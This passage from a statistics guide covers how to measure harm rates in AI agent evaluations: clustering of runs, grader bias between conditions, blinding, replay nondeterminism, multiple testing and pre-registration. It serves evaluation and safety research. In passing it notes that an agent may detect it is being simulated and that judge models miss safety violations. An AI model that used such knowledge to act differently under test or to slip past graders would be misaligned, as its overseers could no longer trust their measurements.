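For 20 prompts with 50 runs each and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as $1{,}000 / 15.7 \approx 64$ independent runs. Adding more runs of the same 20 prompts could not raise that number above $20 / 0.3 \approx 67$. Spreading the 1,000 runs over 200 prompts would raise it to about 455.

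A correlation of 0.3 is low for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave two models with web search the same questions 64 times each. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. At 0.77, the 1,000 runs would give about as much information as 26 independent runs. These figures are for correct answers, and harm may cluster differently, so an analyst should estimate $\rho$ from a pilot with two or three runs of each prompt.

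Even a small correlation between runs can change a conclusion. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies an agent that writes to its own memory, with ten runs for each of 36 facts. The outcome of interest occurred in 12.2% of runs whose memory came to hold several values and 1.9% of those with only two. If the runs were independent, this difference would just reach significance ($z = 1.99$). The correlation between runs for the same fact was only 0.077, but allowing for it widened the 95% interval to between −3 and +23 percentage points, which includes zero. The number of values was also an intermediate behaviour that nobody could assign, and only 11.6% of runs had several. The paper estimates that it would take about 1,405 runs to get enough with several values for a comparison, which could still be confounded.

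### More prompts or more continuations?

The number of independent continuations needed in each arm of an experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the 5% level, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two harm rates. For a 10-point difference near 50%, this gives $7.84 \times 0.5 / 0.01 \approx 390$.

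If the question is about one incident, 390 continuations per arm are enough. They all start from the same prefix, so differences between prompts don't matter, and the analyst should spend the whole budget on continuations.

For a question about prompts in general, the design matters more than the number of runs. The table shows what an analyst could learn from 1,000 runs of 20 prompts, with a harm rate near 50% and $\rho = 0.3$.

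| Design | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 10 prompts in one arm and 10 in the other | ±25 points |
| All 20 prompts in both arms, same effect on each | ±5 points |
| All 20 prompts in both arms, effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 points | ±7 points |

Using every prompt in both arms removes baseline differences in how dangerous the prompts are from the comparison. The uncertainty then depends on how much the *effect* varies between prompts, so the relevant correlation is that of the paired differences, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. Applying the ordinary design effect would overstate the uncertainty. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate, but the clustering made comparisons between models more precise because every model had answered every prompt.

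In the last row of the table, unlimited continuations from the same 20 prompts would narrow the interval only to about ±4 points. Only new prompts can narrow it further. New prompts also cost more to write and check than new runs, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of runs per prompt when estimating a single rate:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance within prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

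With $\rho = 0.3$ and prompts that cost 20 times as much as runs, the optimal number of runs per prompt is $\sqrt{(0.7/0.3) \times 20} \approx 7$. When estimating an effect, the relevant variance is how much the effect varies between prompts. This is often smaller than the variance of the outcome between prompts, so more runs per prompt may be worthwhile.

Zhou and colleagues also show why an interval can't be interpreted until the analyst says which problems it covers. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the original 99.

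A report also needs to be clear about which unit it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a developer's safety report that counted failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses to each. From those figures, readers can't calculate the share of *responses* that failed, which is what users would experience.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals are unreliable with as few as 20 prompts. An analyst can resample whole prompts, with all their runs, to see how much the result changes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that accounts for clustering.

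### Graders that treat the conditions differently

A grader's mistakes distort a comparison most when they are more common in one condition than the other. Anthropic was more confident in the differences between its replay conditions than in the absolute rates, which makes sense only if its graders made similar mistakes in each condition.

Suppose a company tests a warning that has no effect, and 30% of runs are harmful whether they include the warning or a neutral line. The grader reads the whole log, and seeing the warning makes it more likely to label a run harmful.

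| | Neutral line | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 30% | 30% |
| Harmful runs that the grader catches | 80% | 95% |
| Harmless runs that it wrongly flags | 5% | 15% |
| Harm rate that it reports | 27.5% | 39% |

The warning seems to raise harm by 11.5 points. If people check a random sample of runs from each condition, the company can estimate both of the grader's error rates and correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

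$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Correcting each condition with its own error rates gives $(0.275 - 0.05)/0.75 = 30\%$ for the neutral line and $(0.39 - 0.15)/0.80 = 30\%$ for the warning. If the company instead uses the average error rates for both conditions, it gets 22.6% and 37.4%. The false effect is then 14.8 points, larger than the 11.5 points it would see with no correction.

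Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting the judges' scores with error rates shared across both models made Gemma look 33 points worse according to one judge and 22 according to the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so using error rates from another agent is no safer.

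The formula can also give a wider interval than the human labels alone. Suppose the company has 1,000 independent runs in each condition and people check 200 of them. The corrected difference has an interval of about ±9.3 points, compared with ±9.0 using only the human labels.

A better approach starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust for luck in which runs people checked. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use an estimator of this form:

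$$\text{human rate in sample} - \beta\,(\text{grader's rate in sample} - \text{grader's rate in all runs})$$

Suppose people find harm in 31% of the 200 checked runs with the warning. The grader flags 41% of those runs but 39% of all 1,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many harmful runs. With $\beta = 0.7$, the estimate is $0.31 - 0.7 \times 0.02 = 29.6\%$. The grader's bias cancels out because it affects both rates equally. The choice of $\beta$ affects only the precision. With the best value, the interval for the difference between conditions narrows to about ±6.6 points. In Fiedler's biology test, a related method called PPI++ got the direction right with both judges but overestimated Gemma's advantage, at 13 to 15 points instead of the true 4.8.

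*Blinding* the grader to the condition prevents much of the problem. Before grading, the company can replace the warning and the neutral line with the same placeholder and shuffle the logs. The agent may still mention the warning later, so the company can also ask a separate copy of the grader to guess each run's condition. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. The grading instructions need checking as well. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an audit which found that the judges' prompt had included the average human scores that the study then compared with the models' scores.

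Hiding the condition does not help if the edit changes how the agent writes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether six models could find errors planted in 416 runs of a medical agent. When the models could also read the agent's reasoning, their detection rate for misreported clinical values fell by 18 points. An edit that makes an agent explain itself more could therefore lower the measured rate of harm without preventing any harm.

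A simple program is often a better grader than a judge model for harms that the program can recognise. According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge model with the full transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed rules had found in the tool calls. Repeating a rating with the same model adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

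### Replays that do not reproduce the run

Replaying a run at temperature zero may still not reproduce it. In the test mentioned earlier, from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 completions of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman gave 80 distinct answers. At the 103rd token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City".

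The completions differed because the server added numbers in an order that depended on how many requests it was processing at once. The resulting rounding differences can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed-order software took 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

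Analysts who run an open-weight model themselves can use such software, but they should also record the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can change the output. An exact replay reproduces only one of the paths the agent might have taken, so estimating a harm rate still requires sampling many continuations.

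These small differences affect whole evaluations. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

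When an analyst compares individual runs, as in methods that keep later random numbers fixed, the differences that appear in *null replays* (replays with no edit) set the smallest effect worth reporting.

When the analyst compares harm rates, the placebo continuations already include this noise. A second set of placebo continuations can test the experimental setup. If the harm rate is 45%, the rates in two sets of 200 should differ by less than about 10 percentage points 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests that something other than chance separates the sets, such as a file that one continuation left behind for the next.

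The model may also have changed between the two sets, since providers update hosted models. Running the conditions in random order over the same period prevents an update from affecting only one of them. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reran its unmodified coding agent alongside each new group of candidates. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, a difference well within the expected variation.

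### Tools that act on the world

Continuing a run 400 times may mean sending 400 emails or issuing 400 refunds. To avoid this, someone has to replace the tools that take these actions with simulated ones, and the simulation can introduce errors.

The safest version is a program that keeps its own records. In the simulated retailer that Canale and Soulis built, every customer, order and refund is an entry in a data structure that the software can restore exactly. The same tool call in the same state always gives the same result. When they tested the program that judges success on 720 tasks, it always passed a solver that knew the correct answers and always failed an agent that did nothing.

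Using a language model to simulate the tool results is more flexible but riskier. If the simulator's input shows that an edit has made a server look real, its later results may become more realistic. The measured effect would then combine the effect of the edit itself with the effect of the change in the simulator's output. Giving the simulator only the tool call and the current state of the environment reduces this risk. An analyst can also feed it the original run's tool calls and compare its results with the recorded ones. The agent may also detect that it is in a simulation, so the analyst should count how often it says so in each condition.

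### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

An analyst who tests enough steps will find one that seems to matter. If none of 20 steps has an effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The *Holm correction* allows for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Canale and Soulis compared 78 pairs of diagnosing models, and after this correction even the 19-point gap between the best and worst scores was not significant.

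Picking the step with the largest estimated effect also exaggerates that effect. Suppose each of 20 steps raises the rate of harm by 5 percentage points. Comparing 200 continuations with each step to 200 without it gives estimates with a standard error of about 5 points, and the largest of the 20 estimates will average about 14 points. Running new continuations for the chosen step and reporting only the new estimate avoids this bias.

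An analyst who replays ten incidents and writes up the most striking one should say that ten were replayed. A better approach is to draw runs at random from a defined set and report how many were excluded and why.

Adding continuations until the result becomes significant is another form of selection. Checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Analysts who want to check early can fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold, or they can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that remains valid however often they check. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence for monitoring agents.

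*Pre-registration* limits these choices by recording them, with a date, before the data exist. Mahale published a plan for an experiment comparing what monitoring tools highlight with what caused an agent's decision. The plan names one main comparison and labels the rest exploratory. Some details depended on measurements not yet taken, so Mahale specified rules for them instead of numbers. For example, the sample size would depend on the variation in null replays. Mahale later found the flaw in one planned statistic, the share of an effect that passes through later steps, and recorded the correction in a dated log without changing the original plan.

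It also helps to test the whole analysis on simulated runs whose true cause is known, such as Mahale's four-step chain. Mahale first assumed that reusing random numbers would make two versions of a run agree as often as possible, but a simulation showed this was wrong. An analyst should include some simulated runs in which nothing has an effect, and put them through the same selection, grading and correction as the real ones. If the analysis finds an effect in many more than 5% of these simulations, something in it is producing false positives.

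### A checklist for the report

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for the earlier experiment, in which a company added a notice about a credential file to a folder listing.

| What to state | The folder notice |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does adding the notice change the rate of harm, by any route? |
| Unit | One run of each of 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts |
| Comparison | Software chose the listing at random, separately for benign and malicious prompts |
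| Placebo | A neutral line of the same length in the same place |
| Whether the edit registered | How often the agent's reasoning mentioned the notice, and what separate copies of the run said the file was for |
| Uncertainty | −9 points for benign prompts (95% interval −12 to −6) and +8 for malicious ones (+2 to +14), with the grader's error rates in each condition |
| Prompts to which the result applies | Requests like the ones the company wrote, in runs where the agent lists the folder |
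| Wording that matches the evidence | "The notice reduced harm from these benign prompts by about 9 points", but not "agents misuse the file because they don't know that they need approval" |
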